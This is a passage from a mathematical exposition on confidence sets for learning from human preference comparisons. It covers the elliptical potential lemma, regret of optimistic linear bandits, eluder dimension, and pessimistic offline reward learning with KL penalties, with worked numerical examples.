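where $\gamma$ is the curvature constant and $S$ the limit on the length of $\theta$. All constants are now explicit. In the example with 400 comparisons of A and B and four of A and C, the determinant ratio is $401\times5=2005$. With $M=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, $\beta$ is about 21. The inequality for fixed pairs, with its constants written out, gives about 20 on the same data.

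The gap widens as data accumulate. A determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, and a trace is their sum. If no $u_t$ is longer than $L$, the trace of $V_T$ is at most $d\lambda+TL^2$, and the product is largest when all eigenvalues are equal, so

$$\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det V_0}\le d\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

When each comparison depends on the earlier ones, the radius grows like $\sqrt{d\log T}$, compared with $\sqrt d$ for pairs fixed in advance. With two features and a million comparisons, it could reach 31 instead of 20. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, call this the "price of adaptivity". They cite Tor Lattimore's 2023 proof that the logarithm is unavoidable for adaptive designs in general. *Near-optimal inference in adaptive linear regression* (2021) also proves a lower bound on the width of any confidence interval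 that stays valid under adaptive collection.

The radius that allows for this dependence used to be much larger. Dani, Hayes and Kakade's 2008 radius is about $172R$ for $d=2$, $T=1000$ and $\delta=0.05$. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues set out to improve it, and the noise part of their radius is at most $4.3R$ in the same case with $L=\lambda=1$. In a two-dimensional simulation with noise of standard deviation 0.1, the same optimistic strategy lost far less reward with the smaller sets.

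### The elliptical potential lemma

A valid set at every round is only half of what an optimistic learner needs. It also has to become small where the learner looks. Let $w_t=\|u_t\|_{V_{t-1}^{-1}}$ be the width of the vector chosen on round $t$, measured just before the answer arrives. The elliptical potential lemma limits the total of these widths:

$$\sum_{t=1}^T\min(1,w_t^2)\;\le\;2\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det V_0}\;\le\;2d\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big).$$

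The proof follows the determinant of the data matrix from round to round. Adding $u_tu_t^\top$ to $V_{t-1}$ gives

$$V_t=V_{t-1}^{1/2}\big(I+zz^\top\big)V_{t-1}^{1/2},\qquad z=V_{t-1}^{-1/2}u_t.$$

The matrix in brackets has one eigenvalue of $1+\|z\|^2$, and all its others are 1. Since $\|z\|^2=w_t^2$, each query multiplies the determinant by $1+w_t^2$, and after $T$ rounds

$$\frac{\det V_T}{\det V_0}=\prod_{t=1}^T(1+w_t^2).$$

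Taking logarithms and using $\min(1,a)\le2\log(1+a)$, which holds for every $a\ge0$, gives the first inequality of the lemma. The bound on the determinant derived above gives the second.

For a fixed radius, the volume of the confidence ellipsoid is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det V_t}$. A query of width 1 divides the volume by $\sqrt2$, while one of width 0.1 shrinks it by only half a percent. The determinant grows at most polynomially in $T$, so the learner cannot keep making wide queries.

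The cap at 1 is needed because the first queries can have squared widths as large as $L^2/\lambda$. It is unnecessary if $\lambda\ge L^2$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, but only logarithmically. *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) generalises the lemma to starting matrices close to zero.

The argument predates the bandit literature that made it well known. *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) traces it at least to Lai, Robbins and Wei's work on regression in 1979. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (Carpentier, Vernade and Abbasi-Yadkori, 2020) gives another proof and calls the lemma a key component in analysing the main optimistic algorithms for linear bandits.

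### How many queries the lemma needs

Each term in the sum is at most 1, so the sum is at most $T$, and the lemma is informative only when its bound is below $T$. The table gives the bound for $L=\lambda=1$. The last row uses 4,096 features, the size of the last hidden layer in some language models with about 7 billion parameters.

| Features $d$ | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 100,000 queries |
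|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 34 | 43 |
| 100 | 480 | 923 | 1,382 |
| 4,096 | 1,790 | 10,124 | 26,504 |

With two features, the bound is reasonably close to the true sum. If a learner alternates between two perpendicular directions for 1,000 comparisons, the squared widths in each direction run 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and the sum over both directions is 13.6.

With 4,096 features, the bound is useless until $T$ reaches roughly 10,300, because before then it exceeds the number of queries. Even at 100,000 queries, it allows a typical width of about 0.5 before multiplication by the radius $\beta$. The bound can be looser for comparisons than the table suggests, because Xiong and colleagues allow feature vectors of length 1, so the difference between two can have length 2. With $L=2$, the bound exceeds $T$ until about 27,000 comparisons.

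A sharper proof would improve the bound only slightly, because the constant 2 can be lowered to $1/\log2\approx1.44$ but no further. With that constant and $L=\lambda=1$, the bound is below $T$ whenever $T>d$. No general bound can be below $T$ when $T\le d$, because a learner that queries $d$ perpendicular directions once each has a width of exactly 1 at every query.

A variant of the lemma counts wide queries instead of adding up widths. Suppose $N$ queries had a width of at least $\epsilon$. Leaving out all the other queries makes the data matrix smaller, so these $N$ widths can only increase, and the determinant formula gives

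$$(1+\epsilon^2)^N\le\Big(1+\frac{NL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)^d.$$

This bound does not depend on the total number of rounds. With two features and $L=\lambda=1$, at most about 1,300 queries can ever have a width above 0.1.

### From widths to regret

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use these results to bound regret in a linear bandit. On each round the learner picks one option with features $u_t$ and observes its reward directly, with noise. The available options may change between rounds, as responses do when the prompt changes. Rewards lie between −1 and 1. Direct observation involves no logistic curve, so the radius is simply

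$$\beta=R\sqrt{\log\frac{\det V_T}{\det V_0}+2\log\frac1\delta}+\sqrt\lambda\,S.$$

Their algorithm considers every combination of an available option and a parameter in the current confidence set. It finds the combination $(u_t,\tilde\theta_t)$ with the highest reward and plays $u_t$. Let $u_t^*$ be the truly best option. If the confidence set contains $\theta^*$, the loss on round $t$ is

$$\begin{aligned}
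\ell_t&=\langle\theta^*,u_t^*\rangle-\langle\theta^*,u_t\rangle\\
&\le\langle\tilde\theta_t,u_t\rangle-\langle\theta^*,u_t\rangle\\
&=\langle\tilde\theta_t-\hat\theta_{t-1},u_t\rangle+\langle\hat\theta_{t-1}-\theta^*,u_t\rangle\\
&\le2\beta\,w_t.
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses optimism. The learner considered the best option paired with the true parameter, so the combination it chose must have had at least as high a value. The third line adds and subtracts the estimate. Both $\tilde\theta_t$ and $\theta^*$ lie within $\beta$ of the estimate, so applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to each term gives the last line. The best option no longer appears after the second line, and the only width in the final bound on the loss is that of the option the learner played.

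No loss exceeds 2, so if $\beta\ge1$ then $\ell_t\le2\beta\min(1,w_t)$. The regret over $T$ rounds is

$$\begin{aligned}
\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t&\le\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T\ell_t^2}\\
&\le2\beta\sqrt{T\sum_{t=1}^T\min(1,w_t^2)}\\
&\le2\beta\sqrt{2dT\log\Big(1+\frac{TL^2}{d\lambda}\Big)}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first step uses Cauchy-Schwarz again, and the last uses the potential lemma. Since $\beta$ grows like $\sqrt{d\log T}$, the regret is at most of order $d\sqrt T\log T$, so the average regret per round falls towards zero.

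The theorem's limit on average loss falls slowly at first. With two features, $R=L=\lambda=S=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the limit is 1.67 over 1,000 rounds, when the largest possible loss is 2, and 0.097 over a million rounds. For comparisons, $\beta$ also has the factor $1/\gamma$, and the learner has to pick two responses per round, which raises separate questions about how to choose pairs.

No algorithm can improve on order $d\sqrt T$ in general, so only the logarithm can be improved. Half of it comes from the radius and half from the potential lemma. Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove the half that comes from the lemma, but only for sets of options with a smoothly curved boundary, such as a ball.

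Finding the best combination is NP-hard in general, so running this algorithm every round may be impractical. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore recompute $\tilde\theta_t$ only when the determinant has grown by a factor $1+C$ since the last time. The determinant's growth is limited, so this happens at most

$$\frac{d\log(1+TL^2/(d\lambda))}{\log(1+C)}$$

times, and the main term of the regret bound grows only by a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$. With two features and $C=1$, a learner needs at most 17 updates in 1,000 rounds. In their simulation, a version that used about 350 times less computation had similar regret. Rare updates also suit human feedback, which developers usually collect in batches.

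### Effective dimension

The usual reply to the discouraging numbers for 4,096 features is that most of those features hardly vary. The first inequality in the lemma uses the determinant itself, and $d$ enters only through the worst case in which the queries spread evenly over all directions. *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) proves a version without $d$. It measures each width just after the query instead of just before, which makes the cap at 1 unnecessary, and bounds the sum of the squares by

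$$\log\det\Big(I+\frac1\lambda K\Big)=\sum_i\log\Big(1+\frac{\sigma_i}\lambda\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the $T\times T$ matrix of inner products between the queried vectors, and $\sigma_i$ are its eigenvalues. Directions with eigenvalues far below $\lambda$ contribute almost nothing. One common definition of the effective dimension divides this quantity by $\log(1+TL^2/\lambda)$, which gives roughly the number of directions that contribute significantly.

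Suppose 10,000 queries of length 1 use 4,096 features, and the eigenvalues fall off in proportion to $1/i^2$. With $\lambda=1$, the log-determinant is about 237 and the effective dimension about 26. The lemma's bound on the sum of squared widths is then 475, compared with 10,124 if the eigenvalues were all equal. The radius $\beta$ depends on the same log-determinant, so it is also smaller.

Ignoring the small directions is safe only because we assume that $\theta$ has length at most $S$. If responses barely differ in some feature, that feature can cause a large difference in reward only through a large weight, which the bound on $\theta$ rules out. A reward that depends heavily on a rare or faint feature needs a large $S$, which increases the term $\sqrt\lambda\,S$ in the radius.

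The eigenvalues also depend on which questions the learner asks. Developers can compute them for data they already have, but an optimistic learner seeks out directions with wide intervals, which are those with small eigenvalues in the earlier data. A guarantee made in advance must therefore hold for every sequence of questions the learner might ask. *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) gives such a guarantee for kernel methods, in which the number of features may be infinite. Under conditions on how fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay, the number of wide intervals is at most proportional to the maximum information gain, which is half the largest log-determinant that any $T$ queries can produce.

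### Directions that nobody queried

The potential lemma holds for any sequence of vectors, even one produced by poorly chosen comparisons. If annotators compare A with B on every round, the squared widths of those comparisons shrink quickly and their sum stays well within the lemma's bound. But the width of C against A stays at its starting value, however many labels the annotators provide.

So the lemma bounds widths only along the directions that the learner queried. The regret proof uses optimism to handle the other directions. An optimistic learner with a valid confidence set skips an option only when the highest reward the set allows for it is no better than the highest reward the set allows for another option, and in that case the missing information does not harm the regret bound.

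Ben Yahmed and colleagues show that too small a bonus for uncertainty can keep a learner from ever playing the best option. In their example, the options fill a diamond with corners at $(\pm1,0)$ and $(0,\pm\tfrac12)$, and the true parameter is $(\tfrac14,1)$. The best option is $(0,\tfrac12)$, with a reward of 1/2, while $(1,0)$ has a reward of 1/4. The learner multiplies each width by a fixed number $\alpha$ instead of the valid radius $\beta$. With $\lambda=1$, noise of standard deviation 1/8 and any $\alpha$ up to 3/16, about half of all runs play only $(1,0)$ or $(-1,0)$ and lose at least 1/4 on every round. In those runs, the width along the second coordinate stays at 1 forever, even though the sum of the queried widths always satisfies the lemma.

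The same small bonus works when the set of options has a curved boundary, with no corners or flat faces. A slight change in the optimistic parameter then always moves the chosen option a little, so the learner ends up exploring every direction. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that regret on such sets grows like $\sqrt T$, up to logarithms, for every positive $\alpha$. In their simulations on a ten-dimensional ball, a multiplier of 5 gave about 40% less regret than the valid radius of 20, although the true parameter was outside the smaller confidence set in about three quarters of the rounds. However, a finite list of responses to a prompt forms a shape with corners and flat faces, like the diamond, so this result does not justify small bonuses for language models.

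With a fixed dataset, the learner cannot query the neglected directions. The lemma still limits the widths of the comparisons in the dataset, but a trained policy may produce responses unlike any in those comparisons. Offline guarantees therefore rely instead on a coverage assumption, that the collected comparisons represent the responses of the policy being evaluated.

### The eluder dimension

A reward that is not linear in known features has no data matrix and no determinant. In 2013, Russo and Van Roy proposed the eluder dimension as a substitute that applies to any class $\mathcal F$ of reward functions. It is the length of the longest sequence of queries in which no answer can be predicted from the answers to the earlier queries.

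Fix a tolerance $\epsilon>0$. A query $a$ is $\epsilon$-independent of earlier queries $a_1,\dots,a_n$ if the class contains two functions $f$ and $g$ that nearly agree on the earlier queries but disagree on the new one:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(a_i)-g(a_i)\big)^2\le\epsilon^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad|f(a)-g(a)|>\epsilon.$$

The eluder dimension at scale $\epsilon$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every query is independent of the ones before it, using the same tolerance of $\epsilon$ or larger throughout. The answer to a query that depends on the earlier ones is predictable, because any two functions that give similar answers to the earlier queries also give similar answers to this one.

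For linear rewards, the determinant argument gives the dimension almost directly. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the parameters of $f$ and $g$, which has length at most $2S$, and set $\lambda=\epsilon^2/(4S^2)$. The first condition implies $\|\Delta\|_V^2\le2\epsilon^2$. By Cauchy-Schwarz, the second can then hold only if the new query has a squared width above 1/2, and such a query multiplies the determinant by more than 3/2. A sequence of $N$ independent queries must therefore satisfy

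$$\Big(\frac32\Big)^N\le\Big(1+\frac{4S^2L^2N}{d\epsilon^2}\Big)^d,$$

which limits $N$ to order $d\log(SL/\epsilon)$. With two features, $S=L=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, no such sequence has more than 44 queries. *A Free Lunch from the Noise* (2021) works out an explicit formula along the same lines, and it gives about 68 in this case.

The regret proof still works when the eluder dimension replaces $d$. For a finite class, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) bounds the regret of an optimistic learner by roughly the square root of the product of $T$, the eluder dimension and $\log|\mathcal F|$. *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses a related coefficient that bounds the total squared uncertainty along any sequence of actions, as the potential lemma does for linear rewards. Xiong and colleagues state that their analysis extends to general reward classes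 through such complexity measures, which in effect assume some low-rank structure in the reward model.

Neural networks may not have that structure. Even for a single ReLU neuron, which outputs zero until a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, the eluder dimension is exponential in the number of inputs. A high-dimensional space contains exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, and a neuron can respond to one of them while outputting zero on all the rest. The next query could therefore return a nonzero value even if every earlier one returned zero. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* describes the eluder dimension as too pessimistic here, because a different algorithm learns this class with far fewer queries than the eluder dimension suggests.

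## Why subtract uncertainty when the comparisons are already collected?

In the three-response example, an optimistic learner favours C because its reward could be as high as 1.15. The learner then deploys C, and because the dataset is fixed, no new labels can correct the choice if it is wrong. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls optimism counterproductive on fixed data for this reason. A pessimistic learner subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it.

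### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues starts from the maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat\theta$, its confidence ellipsoid and a reference vector $v$. For a policy $\pi$, let

$$\psi(\pi)=\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi}[\phi(x,a)]-v$$

be its average features relative to $v$. The pessimistic value of $\pi$ is the lowest value it has anywhere in the ellipsoid:

$$L(\pi)=\min_{\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_V\le\beta}\langle\theta,\psi(\pi)\rangle=\langle\hat\theta,\psi(\pi)\rangle-\beta\,\|\psi(\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

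The learner picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $L$. The penalty is the radius times the width of the policy's average features, so errors on different prompts can partly cancel.

To bound the loss, suppose the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, which happens with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then $L(\pi)\le\langle\theta^*,\psi(\pi)\rangle$ for every policy at once. This includes $\hat\pi$, even though the learner chose it using the same data. Whatever errors in $\hat\theta$ made $\hat\pi$ look good, its pessimistic value is still no higher than its true value. And since $\hat\pi$ has the highest pessimistic value, $L(\hat\pi)\ge L(\pi)$ for any comparator policy $\pi$. Leaving out the KL penalty for now, so that $J$ is just the average true reward, we get

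$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)&=\langle\theta^*,\psi(\pi)\rangle-\langle\theta^*,\psi(\hat\pi)\rangle\\
&\le\langle\theta^*,\psi(\pi)\rangle-L(\hat\pi)\\
&\le\langle\theta^*,\psi(\pi)\rangle-L(\pi)\\
&=\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta,\psi(\pi)\rangle+\beta\|\psi(\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}\\
&\le2\beta\,\|\psi(\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}.
\end{aligned}$$

This is Theorem 3.2 of Zhu and colleagues, who absorb the factor 2 into their unspecified constant. The final bound depends only on how well the comparisons cover the comparator, and no longer involves the chosen policy. The comparator is usually the best policy, but it can be any policy.

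### Covering one policy or all of them

The same calculation for a greedy learner, which maximises $\langle\hat\theta,\psi(\pi)\rangle$ with no penalty, gives

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta,\psi(\pi)-\psi(\hat\pi)\rangle\le\beta\,\|\psi(\pi)-\psi(\hat\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}.$$

This bound has no factor of 2, and greedy training is fine if the data cover everything well. But the bound depends on the greedy policy, which could be any policy until the labels arrive. A guarantee in advance therefore needs data that cover every policy the learner might pick. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes this all-policy coverage from single-policy coverage, which is enough for pessimism.

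However, pessimism is harder to implement. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that the pessimistic learner has to average over the distribution of prompts and needs both the size of the statistical error and the coverage of each candidate policy. A greedy learner doesn't need any of this.

Coverage in feature space does not require the comparator's responses to appear in the data. Importance sampling, the standard way to evaluate a policy without a reward model, needs much stronger coverage. It reweights each logged response by the ratio of its probabilities under the new and old policies, and Jiang and Xie's error bound grows with the square root of the largest ratio. If a trained language model makes every token up to 1.1 times as likely as the reference policy does, the ratio for a 200-token response can reach about 190 million. The feature-based bound contains no such ratio, but it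 assumes that the reward is linear in the features.

### What the reference vector does to the bound

Subtracting $v$ from all features leaves reward differences unchanged, but it can decide whether the bound is useful. Take Zhu and colleagues' two responses with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$ again, and suppose the first is the best. After $n$ comparisons, the data matrix is diagonal with entries $\lambda$ and $\lambda+n$, and the width of the first response is

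$$\sqrt{\frac1\lambda+\frac1{\lambda+n}}\ \text{ for } v=(0,0),\qquad \frac1{\sqrt{\lambda+n}}\ \text{ for } v=(1,0).$$

Without a reference vector, the width is at least $1/\sqrt\lambda$, so it diverges as $\lambda$ goes to zero. Increasing $\lambda$ does not solve this, because the radius contains the term $\lambda S^2$, which makes $\beta$ at least $c\sqrt\lambda\,S$. The product of $\beta$ and the width is therefore at least $cS$ for every $\lambda$ and every $n$, so more labels cannot bring the bound below $cS$. With the reference vector $v=(1,0)$, the bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

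### A problem where greedy training keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.9 uses a single prompt with four responses. The true parameter is $(-1,\,0.1)$ if we leave out a third coordinate that is zero for every response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $\hat\theta_1+\hat\theta_2$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1 | $\hat\theta_1$ |
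| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | $\hat\theta_2$ |

Annotators compare $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, and $a_2$ with $a_3$ in the remaining one. The worse response, $a_2$, wins that comparison with probability 27%. If it does, the likelihood favours making $\hat\theta_1$ as large as the limit on the length of $\theta$ allows. Once $\hat\theta_1$ is positive, $a_1$ has a higher estimate than $a_4$, and $a_2$ has a higher estimate than $a_3$, whatever $\hat\theta_2$ is. The greedy learner therefore picks $a_1$ or $a_2$ and loses at least 1 compared with $a_4$. More comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ do not help because they give no information about the first coordinate.

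The theorem gives an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. The published proof uses a concentration step stated only for $n>500$, but the result also holds for smaller $n$. After the upset, $\hat\theta_1$ can be zero or negative only if $a_1$ wins at least six comparisons and loses very few, because the length limit then forces a trade-off between the two weights. The chance of this is at most about 2%, so the expected loss is at least 0.26.

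The pessimistic learner does much better on the same data. Nobody compared $a_4$ with anything, but its features point in exactly the direction that separates $a_1$ from $a_2$. With $v=0$ and a negligible $\lambda$, the width of $a_4$ is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, and the loss is at most $2\beta/\sqrt{n-1}$. The widths of $a_1$ and $a_2$ never fall below 1. With $\beta=2$, for illustration, the length limit keeps their estimates too low to overcome the penalty. The learner therefore picks $a_3$ and loses only 0.1 until it has enough data to prefer $a_4$, which takes about 400 comparisons if the estimate of $a_4$ is accurate.

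The construction disadvantages greedy training because one direction gets only a single comparison, however large the dataset becomes. If the numbers of both kinds of comparison grew in proportion, the greedy loss would also vanish. The theorem therefore shows that greedy training can fail even when the data cover the best policy, but not that it usually fails.

### The matching lower bound

With the same coverage, no method can have a much better worst-case guarantee than pessimism. To measure coverage, let $\Lambda$ be $\sqrt n$ times the width of the best policy, so that $\Lambda$ stays constant if a dataset grows without changing its composition. Theorem 3.2 then bounds pessimism's loss by a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$, apart from the factor $1/\gamma$. Zhu and colleagues' Theorem 3.10 proves that for $d>6$, $\Lambda\ge2$ and enough comparisons, there is a feature map with which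 every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ on some problem with coverage $\Lambda$.

The proof uses $d/3$ prompts with three responses each. The third response has a zero feature vector, so its reward is known to be zero. Most comparisons are between the second and third responses, and only a fraction $2/\Lambda^2$ involve the first. On each prompt, the first response is either better or worse than the second by a small amount $\Delta$. Each prompt has only about $6n/(d\Lambda^2)$ comparisons involving the first response, so the learner cannot reliably tell which of the two is better if $\Delta$ is of order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$. Any method then picks the wrong response on a substantial share of prompts, on average over the possible problems.

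The rewards in this construction have a narrow range, so the lower bound contains no factor $1/\gamma$. It therefore does not show that the ellipsoid's strong dependence on $\gamma$ is necessary. The bound also concerns only the hardest problems with a given $\Lambda$, and other methods may do better on easier ones.

### Penalising the policy or each response

Xiong and colleagues extend the argument to the objective with a KL penalty, and give two versions. Option I penalises the policy as a whole and maximises

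$$\langle\hat\theta,\psi(\pi)\rangle-\beta\|\psi(\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)].$$

Option II penalises each response separately. It replaces the estimated reward with

$$\tilde r(x,a)=\langle\hat\theta,\phi(x,a)\rangle-\beta\,\|\phi(x,a)-v\|_{V^{-1}}$$

and uses the Gibbs policy for $\tilde r$. Their Theorem 3.1 gives the guarantees:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Option I:}\quad J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)&\le2\beta\,\big\|\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi}[\phi(x,a)]-v\big\|_{V^{-1}},\\
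\text{Option II:}\quad J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)&\le2\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\,a\sim\pi}\|\phi(x,a)-v\|_{V^{-1}}-\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)].
\end{aligned}$$

For any estimated reward, the loss splits into two reward errors, and Option II follows from this split. When the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, the estimate $\tilde r$ never exceeds the true reward, up to a constant shift. The error on the trained policy's responses, which depends on the same data as the policy, is therefore zero or negative. This leaves the error on the comparator's responses, which is at most $2\beta$ times their average width.

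In the example of five responses, the estimate overrates the fifth by 0.6. Suppose the comparisons justify a penalty of 0.1 for each of the first four responses and 0.7 for the fifth. The penalised rewards are then 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the first response now ranks highest.

| η | True reward, plain estimate | True reward, penalised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
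| 3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.78 |

The penalised policy keeps improving because the penalties happen to rank the best response first again. They would not have done so if the best response had been the poorly covered one.

Option I has the smaller width, by Jensen's inequality. Suppose the data contain little information about how length affects reward, and a policy writes longer answers than usual to half of the prompts and shorter ones to the other half, so that its average length is unchanged. An error in the weight on length then has no effect on the policy's average value, so Option I applies no penalty for length, while Option II penalises almost every answer.

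Option II is easier to compute because it changes only the reward. Developers can pass $\tilde r$ to PPO or any other algorithm that approximates a Gibbs policy. The penalty in Option I depends on the policy's average over all prompts, so one cannot split it into a score for each response. Option I's solution is still a Gibbs policy for some parameter in the ellipsoid, because the maximum over policies and the minimum over parameters can be swapped. But finding that parameter requires recomputing the Gibbs policy's average features for each candidate parameter.

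Averaging over prompts has another drawback. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022) point out in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* that a guarantee for the whole-policy penalty holds only for the prompt distribution used in the average. A penalty on each response, like the one in Jin and colleagues' algorithm, gives a guarantee that holds for every prompt distribution. If users send different prompts after deployment, errors that cancelled in the average may no longer cancel.

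### Never worse than the reference policy

Option I has one property that does not depend on coverage at all. If $v$ is the average feature vector of the reference policy, then $\psi(\pi_0)=0$, and the bound with $\pi_0$ as comparator is zero. Hence $J(\hat\pi)\ge J(\pi_0)$, even if the comparisons are few or badly chosen. The reference policy pays no KL penalty, so this means

$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[r^*]-\mathbb E_{\pi_0}[r^*]\ge\frac1\eta\,\mathbb E_x[\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)].$$

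Any movement away from the reference policy must be offset by a gain in true reward, so the true reward cannot fall below its starting level, as it did with the plain estimate at $\eta=10$. A learner with very little data can satisfy the inequality by returning $\pi_0$ unchanged.

The guarantee still requires that the reward is linear in the features, the ellipsoid contains $\theta^*$, and the learner finds the exact maximum. It also requires the exact average features of the reference policy, which developers would have to estimate from samples. Option II has no such guarantee. Individual responses of the reference policy differ from its average, so they receive different penalties, which can move probability towards typical responses even if they are worse.

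### Confidence sets of other shapes

An ellipsoid limits the total error over all directions, so it has to allow for the possibility that most of the error lies in the one direction that matters. Li and colleagues compare it with other shapes, in a setting where the learner observes noisy rewards directly. For each $p\ge1$ they define the set

$$\big\{\theta:\ \|V^{1/2}(\theta-\hat\theta)\|_p\le d^{1/p}\sqrt{2\log(d/\delta)}\big\},\qquad \|z\|_p=\Big(\sum_i|z_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

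where $V$ has no $\lambda$ term. With $p=2$ this is an ellipsoid. In the limit $p=\infty$, the norm is the largest coordinate, and the set becomes a box that limits the error in each coordinate separately. The three-step argument works for any set that contains $\theta^*$, and here it gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le d^{1/p}\sqrt{8\log(d/\delta)}\;\big\|V^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E_x[\phi(x,\pi^*(x))]\big\|_q,\qquad\frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

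The ellipsoid's bound is proportional to $\sqrt d$ times the ordinary length of the vector, while the box's bound replaces that product with the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. That sum is at most $\sqrt d$ times the length, so the box's bound is never worse. If the vector has only one nonzero entry, the box's bound is smaller by the full factor $\sqrt d$. With 100 features, the ellipsoid's bound then needs 100 times as much data to guarantee the same loss. Jun and colleagues' interval for a single chosen difference avoids the factor $\sqrt d$ in a similar way.

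Li and colleagues also prove that the box is optimal, up to logarithmic factors, for each of these measures of coverage. For any finite $p$, they construct a problem on which the corresponding set does worse by a factor of $d^{1/p}$, again up to logarithmic factors.

The box's coverage measure can also be much more favourable than the usual single-policy concentrability coefficient, which is the worst ratio between how often the best policy produces a response and how often that response appears in the data. Suppose every response has its own parameter and there are 100 equally common prompts. For 99 of them, the best response makes up 1% of the data, but for the last it makes up only one observation in a million. The worst ratio is then 10,000, and the guarantee based on it is of order $1000/\sqrt n$. The box's guarantee is of order $20/\sqrt n$, because it averages over prompts and the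 badly covered one has only 1% of the weight.

The drawback is that the box depends on the coordinate axes. Rotating the features and $\theta$ together leaves every reward unchanged, but can change the box's bound by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. Only $p=2$ is unaffected by rotation. In simulations with 100 features, Li and colleagues compared a problem whose true parameter lay along one of the axes with a randomly rotated problem. The ellipsoid did not benefit from the aligned problem being easier. For a language model, nobody knows in advance which rotation would be favourable, and Li and colleagues leave learning a good one to future work.

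### General reward classes

Pessimism does not need linear rewards. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) fit a reward from a general class by maximum likelihood, build a confidence set around the fit, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case value over that set. Such a set, often called a version space, extends the likelihood-ratio set to general reward classes.

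Width needs a replacement, because there is no data matrix. For a candidate reward $r$, let $D_r$ be the error in its reward difference between two responses to the same prompt. We can then compare how large this error is on average for the comparator, measured against some reference policy, with how large it is on the compared pairs:

$$C(\pi)=\sup_r\frac{\big|\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi,\,a'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[D_r(x,a,a')]\big|}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[D_r(x,a^1,a^2)^2]}}.$$

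A small $C(\pi)$ means that no reward in the class can be both accurate on the data and badly wrong about the comparator. For a linear class, $C(\pi)$ is exactly $\sqrt n$ times the width of $\psi(\pi)$, computed without the $\lambda$ term and with $v$ set to the average feature vector of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The three-step proof then bounds the loss by $C(\pi)$ times the largest root-mean-square error of any reward in the version space, and this error shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

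Zhan and colleagues prove that their method for learning from preferences needs only polynomially many samples to compete with any target policy that the data cover, where a single-policy coefficient measures coverage. They also prove lower bounds showing that some such coverage condition is necessary.

With a general class, it also matters how the learner uses the set. Suppose two reward functions remain plausible for a prompt with responses $x$ and $y$. One gives them rewards of 1 and 0, the other 0.97 and 0.99. A learner that judges each response by its lowest reward chooses $x$, which is at worst 0.02 below the best. Another rule is to pick the reward function whose best response has the lowest value, here the second, and act as if it were true. A learner following this rule chooses $y$, which may fall 1 below the best. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation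 and Partial Coverage* (2026) gives an example of this kind and finds that the second, "value-centric" form of pessimism can be suboptimal, though it is the usual form in part of offline reinforcement learning. With a convex confidence set and a KL penalty, as in Option I, the two rules give the same policy.

### When the best policy is not covered

Since the comparator can be any policy, we can choose the one that gives the strongest guarantee:

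$$J(\hat\pi)\ge\max_\pi\Big\{J(\pi)-2\beta\,\|\psi(\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}\Big\}.$$

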